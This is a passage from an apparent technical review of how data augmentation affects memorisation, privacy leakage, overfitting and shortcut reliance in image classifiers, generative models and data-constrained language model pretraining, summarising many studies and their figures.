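| Small convolutional network | 83.7% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-110 | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 62.9% | 61.9% | 70.1% |

Augmentation raised the wide ResNet's test accuracy from 89.7% to 95.2%, but it still seems to expose the training images when all copies of each are checked. It seems to protect them slightly when only one version is checked.

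Yu and colleagues explain the difference using differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one example can change the trained model. If a training set contains ten copies of each image, each copy has about a tenth of the influence the original would have had. But the ten copies together can have as much influence as the original, so adding copies does not lower the limit on what someone can infer about the image.

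These figures probably overstate the risk from ordinary augmentation. The larger networks trained on ten altered copies of each image and the small one on three, whereas augmentation usually generates a new copy on every pass through the data. All the tests became less successful as Yu and colleagues increased the number of copies. Li and colleagues also note that tests of this kind assume someone knows which copies the network trained on.

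He, Li and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*. They compared six defences using nine membership inference measures, four architectures and six image datasets. Augmentation reduced the success of existing measures the most and made the networks considerably more accurate, which most of the other defences did not. When they adapted the test to account for augmentation, it became more successful, but networks trained with augmentation were still better protected than those trained without it.

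The nine measures in that study do not adjust for how difficult each image is, so they could miss some of the most memorised ones. But Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion about crops and flips with a calibrated measure. For each kind of network, they reported the more successful version of the test: ten altered copies of an image for networks trained with crops and flips, and a single query for those trained without augmentation. The drop from 54.3% to 34.2% is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of a test that ignores the copies. Crops and flips reduce memorisation in the usual setting, though much less than a simple confidence measure can suggest, and other augmentations may add nothing.

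### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training, which uses copies of images altered to mislead the network, doubled the share of CIFAR-100 training images that Li and colleagues could identify as training data and nearly tripled the share on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because the network has to fit every small change around each training image, which gives each image more influence over the result. The increase came largely from images that ordinary networks hardly memorise. For example, a typical image of a raccoon became easier to identify, while an unusual image of a camel, which ordinary networks had already memorised, was about as easy to identify as before. Allowing larger changes to the pixels generally made training images easier to identify.

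However, a network can become more robust without memorising more. Li and colleagues also tested adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's parameters during training so that it settles in a flatter region of the loss. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on adversarial images from 16.9% to 23.9% and reduced the share of training images identified from 68.6% to 39.9%. The network also fitted fewer of its training images, 85.3% instead of 99.5%.

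We would expect this if part of the memorisation comes from robust overfitting. In adversarial training, accuracy on test images altered to fool the network often peaks partway through and then declines, while accuracy on similarly altered training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in 2020 that this decline is large on several datasets, and that stopping training at the peak gave about as much benefit as most of the more elaborate methods that had been proposed. None of the augmentation or regularisation methods they tried did significantly better by itself than early stopping.

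Rebuffi and colleagues found in 2021 that augmentation can help adversarial training after all when combined with weight averaging, which replaces the network's final parameters with a running average of their values during training. Augmentations that join regions of different images, such as CutMix, helped most. So the same augmentation can seem useless or valuable in adversarial training depending on the other techniques used with it, much as mixup did in the membership experiments.

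### Telling images apart without depending on them

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) measures memorisation by giving every training image a random label in addition to its real one. An extra output layer is trained to predict the random label from the network's internal features. Only this layer learns from the random labels, so it can predict them accurately only if the features are specific enough to distinguish individual images.

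With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the extra layer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels, with 100,000 possible labels to choose from. It failed when attached to an untrained network, so the features that distinguish individual images must have developed during training, even though the task only required telling apart the 1,000 ordinary classes.

On CIFAR-100, mixup and label smoothing both reduced accuracy on random labels, but considerable memorisation remained even at mixup's strongest setting. These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that mixup and label smoothing made more CIFAR-100 images identifiable when used without crops and flips. The two groups used different networks and settings, which may explain some of the disagreement, but they also measured different things, accuracy on random labels in one case and the number of identifiable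 images in the other.

Becker and colleagues compared their measure with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores for the same CIFAR-100 images and found a correlation of only 0.08. They give the example of two nearly identical images that are unlike anything else in the dataset. A network trained on one can label the other correctly, so both have low scores, but a network trained on both may still have memorised them. They argue that Feldman and Zhang's score measures how well the rest of the dataset predicts an example, and that their own is a purer measure of memorisation.

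Privacy, though, usually depends on what changes when one example is added to the training data, and the memorisation score measures this. A network's features might distinguish two photographs because one has a tree in the corner, even if the network's predictions don't depend on whether either photograph was in the training set. Consistent with this, a penalty that made the random labels much harder to predict reduced the success of a membership inference test on ImageNet only from 64.3% to 62.3%.

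Becker and colleagues designed this penalty to find out whether memorisation helps accuracy. It discourages the network from forming features that let the extra layer predict the random labels. On the full ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it fell, partly because the test set contains near-duplicates of some training images, so memorising those images helps. When the researchers trained on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty improved accuracy only if the subset contained a large fraction of the images. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the penalty stopped the network from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images.

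The long-tail argument predicts this, since a network with few examples of a class has little to learn from besides those individual examples. The test is not clean, because the penalty may also remove features that are useful for other reasons. But it suggests that reducing memorisation is not a good aim in itself for a developer who cares only about accuracy. Crops and flips improve accuracy because they make unseen images easier to recognise, and lower memorisation is a consequence.

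### Models that generate shapes

A generative model, which produces examples rather than labels, memorises when it reproduces training examples, as a language model does when it repeats a passage from its training text. Augmentation makes this harder to measure, because a model trained on mirrored or rotated examples may produce mirrored or rotated copies, which a simple comparison with the originals would not detect.

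In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied copying in diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case three-dimensional objects. They measured the distance from each generated shape to the nearest training shape, and did the same for real shapes held back from training. If the generated shapes are closer to the training set than the held-back ones are, the model is probably copying. They summarised this comparison in a single score, which is negative when there is evidence of copying. Among earlier chair generators, a model that scored −7.02 produced near-identical replicas, while one that scored 9.25 produced clearly new designs.

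In the augmentation experiment, each training object was rotated about its vertical axis by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. Each object appeared in only one orientation, so the training set did not grow. To check for copying, each generated shape was compared with the training set in all four orientations, and the closest match was kept.

With rotation, the quality of the generated shapes levelled off after about 350,000 training steps, compared with 200,000 without it. Quality was similar at those points, but the score was −1.66 with rotation and −3.12 without it. Longer training normally increases copying in these models, so the two scores understate the improvement. The model still showed signs of copying, although Pu and colleagues note that they generated shapes from the same text descriptions used in training, which may have made the scores worse.

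The same study suggests that image generators are more prone to memorisation than shape generators. The researchers rendered one picture of each of the 50,000 objects and trained an image generator on these pictures, with the same core architecture and descriptions. It reproduced training pictures in cases where the shape generator produced objects with new features. The researchers did not test whether augmentation would have reduced the image generator's memorisation.

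### Models that generate network weights

A shape generator can learn rotational symmetry with some extra training. In *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025), Zeng, Yin and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the training examples are the weights of other neural networks. The hidden units in a network have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections gives an augmented copy of the weights that computes exactly the same function.

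All four generators examined mostly reproduced their training examples or blended them. One of them, HyperDiffusion, generates small networks that each encode a three-dimensional shape. Any two of its training networks were more than 50 units apart, but 94.4% of the networks it generated were within 10 units of a training network. Adding random noise to the training weights produced networks of about the same quality and novelty.

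Zeng and colleagues then added shuffled copies to HyperDiffusion's training data and doubled the length of training. With only one shuffled copy of each network, the model no longer produced meaningful shapes, and with three, training failed to converge. G.pt, another of the generators, already used shuffling as an augmentation, but when the researchers checked every possible ordering, its output still closely matched its training networks. Adding noise to the training weights did not help either. In HyperDiffusion, it reduced the average distance between a generated network and its nearest training example from 7.03 to 3.24.

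Shuffling is an exact symmetry, so the copies are realistic and correctly labelled. One likely reason for the failures is the number of copies a model would need. Four rotations cover every position in the shape experiment, but a hidden layer with only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and a model can learn very little from a few of them about the rest. It then has to reproduce several sets of numbers that look unrelated, with no sign that they describe the same network. Zeng and colleagues suggest building the symmetry into the generator's architecture instead, as researchers have already done for models that classify or edit network weights.

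## Does augmentation help language models that reread the same text?

Developers often train image classifiers on the same images hundreds of times, but they have trained most large language models on each text only once. Training on each text once is becoming harder to sustain. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the computing power spent on training grows fourfold. At those rates, five years would multiply the computing power by about 1,000 and increase the text by less than 20%. A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text repeatedly, but the model eventually overfits.

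### The falling value of repeated text

An ordinary language model learns to predict each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 such models to measure how much they gain from each extra epoch, or pass through the text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss on held-out text only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

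They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

U + 15·U·(1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Training for four epochs is as useful as one pass over about 3.7 times as much text without repetition, and 16 epochs are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much. No number of epochs is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. The formula assumes that repetition never does harm, but in some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, the held-out loss began to rise partway through training. That rise is overfitting in the strict sense, but it doesn't measure the memorisation score.

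Kim and colleagues also saw the loss rise when they trained on 200 million tokens for too many epochs. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Weak regularisation was part of the cause. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2. Once the researchers tuned weight decay along with the learning rate and the number of epochs, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Even then, the best number of epochs was only 8 or 16.

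*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) gives more recent estimates. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. When a model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, it took about ten epochs. With the text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. These models were trained without weight decay or dropout, so a better-regularised model could probably benefit from more epochs.

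Replaying each portion of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte but nearly closed the gap between the losses on seen and unseen text. A small generalisation gap can therefore be as misleading here as in image classification.

### Training on altered sentences

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether augmentation could help a model benefit from more epochs. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the amount usually recommended for that size. Without augmentation, the held-out loss fell to a minimum of 4.015 in epoch 16, then rose for the rest of the run.

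The table shows what each augmentation does to the sentence "the cow ate grass all day", treating each word as one token. In every test, the models read unaltered text from left to right and predicted the next token.

| Augmentation | Example | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the cow ate grass all day | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | the cow (blank) grass all day | 3.910 | 28 |
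| Replace 15% of tokens at random | the cow violin grass all day | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | day all grass ate cow the | 3.910 | 32 |
| Fill in the middle, in half of the sequences | the cow / all day / ate grass | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, usually one | After "the cow", predict "grass" | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict ahead | After "day all violin", predict "cow" | 3.805 | 68 |

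Masking and replacement change the model's input but not the tokens it has to predict. For example, if replacement turns the input into "the cow violin", the model still has to predict "grass". When the text is reversed or the model has to predict further ahead, a marker at the start indicates the task. Fill-in-the-middle splits a sequence into three parts and moves the middle part to the end, so the model sees both sides before it predicts the middle.

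The best combination lowered the loss from 4.015 to 3.805, which is equivalent to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens instead of about 55. It also let the model train for about four times as many epochs before overfitting.

Random replacement did better than masking at both 15% and 30%. The more convincing of Chen and colleagues' two explanations is that the mask never appears in ordinary text, so a model trained with it is partly trained on inputs it will not receive later. They also suggest that a plausible wrong word is harder to detect than a blank, but their program drew replacements uniformly from a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so few of them can have been plausible.

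The paper concludes that fill-in-the-middle gave "no benefit" against overfitting, which began in epoch 16 with or without it. The loss then climbed more steeply with fill-in-the-middle, and by epoch 40 it was higher than the baseline's. Fill-in-the-middle did lower the best loss from 4.015 to 3.947, so a developer who stopped training at the best epoch would get a slightly better model, but could not make use of more passes. The researchers attribute the lack of benefit against overfitting to the rearranged format, which differs more from ordinary text than reversed text does.

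Training the model to predict further ahead helped only when the target was still usually the next token. In the successful version, it was the next token about 64% of the time. When all five prediction distances were equally likely, the lowest loss was 4.016, no better than the baseline, although it came in epoch 32.

Some augmentations also interfered with each other. Replacing 15% of tokens while predicting ahead gave a lowest loss of 3.995, far worse than either method alone. Predicting a token several places ahead depends on the nearby words, and replacement corrupts some of them. Gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of training brought the loss down to 3.909, so part of the conflict was temporary. With only 5% of tokens replaced, replacement, predicting ahead and reversal worked well together.

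These results come from one small model and one small collection of text, and every run eventually overfitted. The best combination raised average accuracy on five benchmarks only from 41.0% to 42.9%, and individual scores at this model size are mostly noise. The weight decay was only 0.033, whereas the best value Kim and colleagues found for a model of the same size was 0.8. The baseline therefore had little protection against overfitting, and stronger weight decay might have provided some of the same benefit as augmentation.

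### Augmentation that hurts until the text repeats

Chai and Xiong tested a milder change, randomising how the tokeniser splits words, which leaves every character of the text in place. A standard tokeniser always splits a word the same way, but a randomised one might split "grassland" into "grass" and "land" on one pass and into "gra", "ssl" and "and" on the next. The table shows the effect on the held-out loss of a model with 45 million parameters.

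| Epochs | Change in loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

The unusual splits make the training text less like the test text. This does more harm than good when the text is repeated only a few times, because there is little overfitting for the splits to reduce. An imperfect image augmentation similarly helps on a small dataset and hurts on a large one. Switching to standard splits for the last fifth of training reduced the harm at up to four epochs but lost some of the benefit at 16. A developer who plans to train on a text only two or three times may therefore do better to leave it unaltered.

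### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are trained on corrupted text from the start. For each sequence, the training program picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. At a rate of one half, the example sentence might become "the (blank) ate (blank) (blank) day". Its six tokens can be hidden in 2⁶ = 64 patterns, whereas an ordinary left-to-right model learns from at most six beginnings of the sentence. The training loss averages over random corruptions, so it is a form of augmented risk.

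In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 100 diffusion models with 100 ordinary (autoregressive) ones. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and showed no sign of overfitting. For diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs, compared with about four for ordinary models. However, diffusion models learn slowly. When model size was chosen for a single pass through the data, their loss after one epoch was 10.65, compared with 7.07 for ordinary models.

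In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with a billion parameters on a billion tokens for 480 epochs. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and 33% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. An ordinary model scored 41% and 29%, and guessing gives 25% on both. Diffusion models also overfitted in longer runs, especially large models with little text. According to the paper's preliminary estimate, they needed at least 100 times as much computing power in training as ordinary models to reach their best results.

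The same paper warns that a rising loss doesn't always mean a worse model. An ordinary model that made 64 passes through 1.5 billion tokens overfitted by this measure, yet it became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in multiple-choice tests. Overconfidence sharply raises the loss where a model is wrong, but it need not change which answer the model ranks first. The harm from rereading may therefore begin some time after the loss starts to rise.

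### Is corruption the reason?

If diffusion models resist overfitting because they see many corrupted versions of each text, corrupting the input of an ordinary model should help too. Studies disagree on whether it does. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that masking did not lower the loss of ordinary models, but training them on the tokens in 16 different orders did, nearly closing the gap with diffusion models. They concluded that the benefit came from the variety of orders. Ni and colleagues found that masking 10% of the input helped ordinary models considerably but still left them well behind diffusion models. They attributed the remaining gap to prediction in any order and to the extra computation diffusion uses.

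Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, came closer to isolating the effect of corrupting the input. They masked an ordinary model's input as in diffusion training, with a new masking rate for each sequence, but still trained it to predict the next token. Over 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens, its loss almost matched the diffusion model's. It averaged 48.0% across six benchmarks, compared with 48.1% for diffusion and 46.8% for ordinary training. The varying masking rate may explain why this worked better than the fixed rates in Ni and colleagues' experiments.

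Diffusion did not have the best scores, though. An ordinary model with weight decay of 0.5 averaged 50.0%, and one with 10% dropout in some of its layers averaged 51.3%. Neither was trained on corrupted input. The earlier comparisons had used weight decay of 0.1, which suits a single pass through the text better than hundreds of passes.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with much stronger weight decay, using 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens.

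| Model | Loss with weight decay of 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay removed diffusion's lead. The figure for diffusion is an upper limit on its loss, so the remaining difference doesn't show that ordinary models are better. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds evidence that corruption and weight decay have much of the same effect. Over 96 epochs, removing weight decay severely harmed ordinary models but barely affected diffusion models. The smoothing view predicts some overlap, since adding noise to the inputs of a linear regression is equivalent to weight decay.

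The overlap is only partial. Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary models on each sequence twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked, and added the two losses. On top of strong weight decay, this lowered the held-out loss at every model size and with every random seed they tried. The gain grew from about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters to about 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. Masking had lowered the loss by 0.105 in Chen and colleagues' weakly regularised model. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that weight decay could have produced much of that larger gain.

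Xu and colleagues extrapolate to very large models and estimate that masking is worth about as much as having 1.3 times the text. The largest improvements came where the preceding text was unusual, for example because it contained a rare name, a mixture of scripts or a broken word. This fits the feature view, because masking makes it harder for the model to rely on one particular run of words. The benchmark results are less convincing. The biggest gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where masking raised accuracy from 45%, which is worse than random guessing, to 55%.

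### Facts a model can recite but not use

Token-level augmentation, such as masking or replacing a few words of a biography, leaves the facts in the same order and mostly in the same phrases. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li studied why this can be a problem. They used biographies of invented people so that they could control every wording the model saw.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a language model could memorise biographies word for word and still fail to answer questions about them. For example, a model that has read "Anna Berg was born on 3 May 1961 in Lund" many times might complete the sentence but be unable to answer "Where was Anna Berg born?", even after being trained to answer such questions about other people in the biographies. The model could answer these questions when the original training text had presented each person's facts in several wordings.

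A model that sees a biography in only one wording can learn that "Lund" follows "born on 3 May 1961 in" without connecting the town to the name. The date predicts the town perfectly in the biography but is missing from the question. If other versions put the town before the date or leave out the date, the name is the only clue that predicts the town in all of them. Repeating the original sentence would instead strengthen the link to the date.

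Held-out loss might not reveal this problem, since it measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, not whether it can use a particular fact. The biographies are also much more uniform than the web. Even without augmentation, web text gives a famous person's birthplace in many wordings, so the problem should be worst for facts that appear in only one or two documents. *KItCAT* (2026) proposes corrupting the input tokens to teach a model such facts with less need for paraphrases.

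### Rewriting the training text

Developers can also have another language model rewrite the text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a published dataset of 486 billion tokens made this way. Some developers prompt the model only for clearer prose, while others have it change the form. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rewriting web pages in the style of an encyclopedia with turning them into questions and answers. The question format is closer to what the models trained on biographies lacked.

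*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) estimates how much original text can be replaced by rewrites. Simple rephrasing helped as much as having 1.48 times the original data. Joining several rewrites of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64 times, and a version with added "latent thoughts" reached 1.80 times. The long documents' advantage in loss over simple rephrasing grew from 0.02 with four rewrites per document to 0.07 with 32, so the benefit of simple rephrasing seems to level off sooner.

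These figures are higher than the 1.3 that Xu and colleagues estimated for masking, but rewriting also brings in outside knowledge. The model that rewrites a document has usually trained on far more text than the developer is assumed to have, and it can pass on some of what it learned. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the rewriting model had 1.7 billion parameters, while the models trained on its output had at most 600 million. Part of the gain from rewritten text therefore comes from using a stronger model, which masking doesn't require. The paper's comparison also left out the computing power used for rewriting.

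Rewriting can improve text as well as vary it. *From Data to Device* (2026) took German web pages that a filter had rated as poor and had a model rewrite them in the style of textbooks or blogs. Models trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on original pages with better ratings. Because the rewriting changed the style and quality of the text as well as its wording, this result is only weak evidence about whether seeing a fact in several wordings makes it easier for a model to use.

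A rewrite can also lose or alter facts in the original text. The German rewriting turned 84 billion tokens into 73 billion, probably by dropping repetitive and colloquial passages. *KItCAT* used a rewriting prompt that forbids adding or removing facts. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains the rewriting model, rewarding it for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that the model being pretrained has not yet learned from. The rewriting model generates a new batch each time the other model stops improving. Masking and random replacement avoid the risk of teaching altered facts, because the model always has to predict the original words.

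## Does augmentation remove shortcuts or shift reliance to others?

Replacing the grass behind every cow in the training images may remove one shortcut but leave others. If most of the cows also stand behind a fence, the network can still use the fence. Augmentation might therefore make the network depend more on the animal, or it might only change which shortcut matters most. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often did worse on images where another was misleading.

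### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object to the right of each car. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training set, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley for a city car or a forest road for a country car, and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow respectively. Both the background and the object are misleading in only 0.25% of the images.

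The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost on images with misleading backgrounds or objects, compared with its accuracy on the mix of images found in the training set.

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Mixup | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 |
| AugMix | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
| Cutout | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
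| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Factual and counterfactual images | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| GroupDRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

The method with factual and counterfactual images trains on cars with their surroundings replaced and on surroundings with the car removed. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) divides the training images into groups, here by car type and one of the shortcuts, and gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, without augmenting the images.

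CutMix made the network much worse on misleading backgrounds and better on misleading objects. One likely reason is that CutMix weights a pasted patch's label by the patch's area, even if the patch contains none of the car, so a patch of empty street still counts towards "city car". The changes from AugMix and Cutout were much smaller, and some of them could be due to random variation between training runs.

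The problem also occurs with GroupDRO, which is not an augmentation method. When given only background labels, GroupDRO reduced the loss from misleading backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from misleading objects. When given only object labels, the reverse happened.

Li and colleagues count a method as amplifying a shortcut if the loss for that shortcut is greater than with ordinary training. By this rule, training on factual and counterfactual images amplified the background shortcut, because the loss rose from 15.3 to 16.0 points. But the same method cut the loss from 69.2 to 19.4 points when both shortcuts were misleading.

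They also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters naming a box factory or a contact person there, but none of the validation photographs in that class do. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. CLIP models gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, so the shortcut also exists in the much larger collections of web images used to train them.

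In one study, researchers froze the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and retrained its final layer on augmented images. Adding watermarks to random training images reduced the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points. Repainting textures made the network less dependent on texture but more dependent on watermarks, which now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Replacing backgrounds also increased its reliance on watermarks.

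These side effects are weak evidence of a shift. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so a six-point difference is three photographs. Networks trained from the start with standard augmentations were also less affected by the watermark. It lowered overall accuracy by 14.8 points for a network trained with CutMix, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50. There is much stronger evidence that networks use the watermark than that other augmentations make them use it more.

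Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each augmentation. Another classifier predicts which kind of change a test image contains and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. On ImageNet, even a model with a single final layer trained on watermarked, repainted and background-swapped images relied less on all three shortcuts than an ordinarily trained model. Augmenting against every known shortcut at once therefore seems to avoid most of the problem.

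### Why removing one shortcut can lower accuracy

Alavi proposed a theory of this effect in November 2026. A shortcut is "covered" if the edits used in training change it at random, so that it no longer predicts the label. For any group of test images, the theory gives a margin:

the strength of the core feature
+ the strengths of the uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label
− the strengths of the uncovered shortcuts that disagree with it

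The model classifies the group correctly if the margin is above zero. Suppose most training cows stand on grass behind a fence and most camels stand on sand with no fence. The animal has strength 1, and the ground and the fence each have strength 2.

| Covered shortcuts | Cow on sand behind a fence | Cow on sand with no fence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 2 + 2 = +1 | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 |
| Fence | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
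| Ground and fence | +1 | +1 |

When nothing is covered, the model correctly identifies the cow behind the fence only because the fence offsets the effect of the sand. Covering the fence makes the model misidentify the cow, and covering the sand as well makes it correct again.

The cow with no fence is in the worst group, where every uncovered shortcut disagrees with the label. Its margin rises from −3 to −1 to +1 as more shortcuts are covered, because a covered shortcut is no longer subtracted. In this theory, covering another shortcut can therefore never lower worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on another group if the shortcut agrees with the label there and is at least as strong as the group's positive margin.

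In general, the core feature only has to be stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts combined, so a developer doesn't always need to cover every shortcut. If the animal had a strength of 3, for example, covering either shortcut would be enough, because 3 − 2 is still positive. It makes sense to cover the strongest shortcuts first.

The theory can also explain the Whac-A-Mole result without a shift in reliance. In the theory, covering the fence does not make the model rely more on the ground, and in the version with noisy data, the weight on the ground stays exactly the same. Accuracy on cows on sand falls because nothing offsets the ground any more. Li and colleagues measured losses of accuracy, which could come from this missing offset or from increased reliance on the other shortcut.

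According to the gradient starvation account, a feature that a deep network learns early slows its learning of others. Removing one shortcut could therefore help the network learn both the remaining shortcuts and the core feature.

### What the theory assumes, and how it did in deep networks

Alavi's proofs concern a linear model with one core feature and any number of shortcuts. Each feature either agrees or disagrees with the label, independently of the others given the label, and the two classes are equally common. The augmentation edits every training image, randomising all the shortcuts it covers and changing nothing else.

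A feature's strength depends on the training data. If features sometimes disagree with the label and data are unlimited, a feature that agrees with the label with probability p has strength log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2.2 for p = 0.9 and 2.9 for p = 0.95. If the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label, strength is the square of the feature's size. In the earlier max-margin example, the animal then has strength 1 and the background has strength 4, so a cow on sand again has a margin of −3.

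When Alavi edited every training image in simulations of the linear model, 98.4% of the drops in accuracy that the theory predicted occurred. When only half of the images were edited, the covered shortcuts kept some influence and only 35% of the predicted drops occurred.

The first test on deep networks used CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a patch in one corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. A normally trained ResNet-18 scored 99.2% on test images with the same correlations and 0% on the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that a network could reach from the animals alone.

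Alavi then compared networks on every group of test images before and after covering one more shortcut. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly covered shortcut had agreed with the label and an uncovered one disagreed. Subtracting the covered shortcut's measured effect from the network's score on each image predicted the size of the changes with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that lost support accounts for much of the Whac-A-Mole effect in these networks.

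One prediction was that groups in which every disagreeing shortcut was already covered would not change, but they lost 8.5 points. The cats and dogs were hard to recognise at this size, and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting the network's mistakes about the animals.

In a larger version with eight shortcuts, covering some of them did not teach the network to ignore the rest. After Alavi covered four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four were misleading. This supports the sceptical view that augmentation protects only against changes like those in training, at least for small artificial shortcuts.

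The same pattern was weaker in real photographs. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds, so both the background and the watermark predicted the type of bird. Covering only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, to 85.8% with the watermark covered and to 98.2% with both covered.

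### Edits that change the wrong thing

Everything so far assumes that the edits don't change the core feature. A program that replaces backgrounds may sometimes paint over the cow, or make it look more like a camel, while the label is still "cow".

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label with probability p, and a share δ of the edits reverse it. In the edited data, the core feature then agrees with the label with probability

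p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

For the worst group to be classified correctly, this has to be higher than the combined reliability of the uncovered shortcuts, written q. Solving for δ gives the largest share of faulty edits the model can tolerate:

δ* = (p − q)/(2p − 1)

If the edits cover every shortcut, q is 0.5, which is chance. With p at 0.95, the limit is then 0.45/0.9, or 50%. If one shortcut with a reliability of 0.9 is left uncovered, the limit falls to 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%. Two such shortcuts that agree with each other have a combined reliability of about 0.99, which is higher than p, so the model gets the worst group wrong even if every edit is perfect.

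In the noise-free version of the theory, a single faulty edit can make the model ignore the core feature. For example, an edit might turn a cow on grass into a camel but leave the label as "cow". If the grass is still visible, a model that fits this example learns to label a camel on grass as a cow, the mistake the developer wanted to prevent. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero as soon as the model had fitted it. Real datasets are usually less fragile, because one genuine photograph of a camel on grass is enough to make the model give the animal some weight again.

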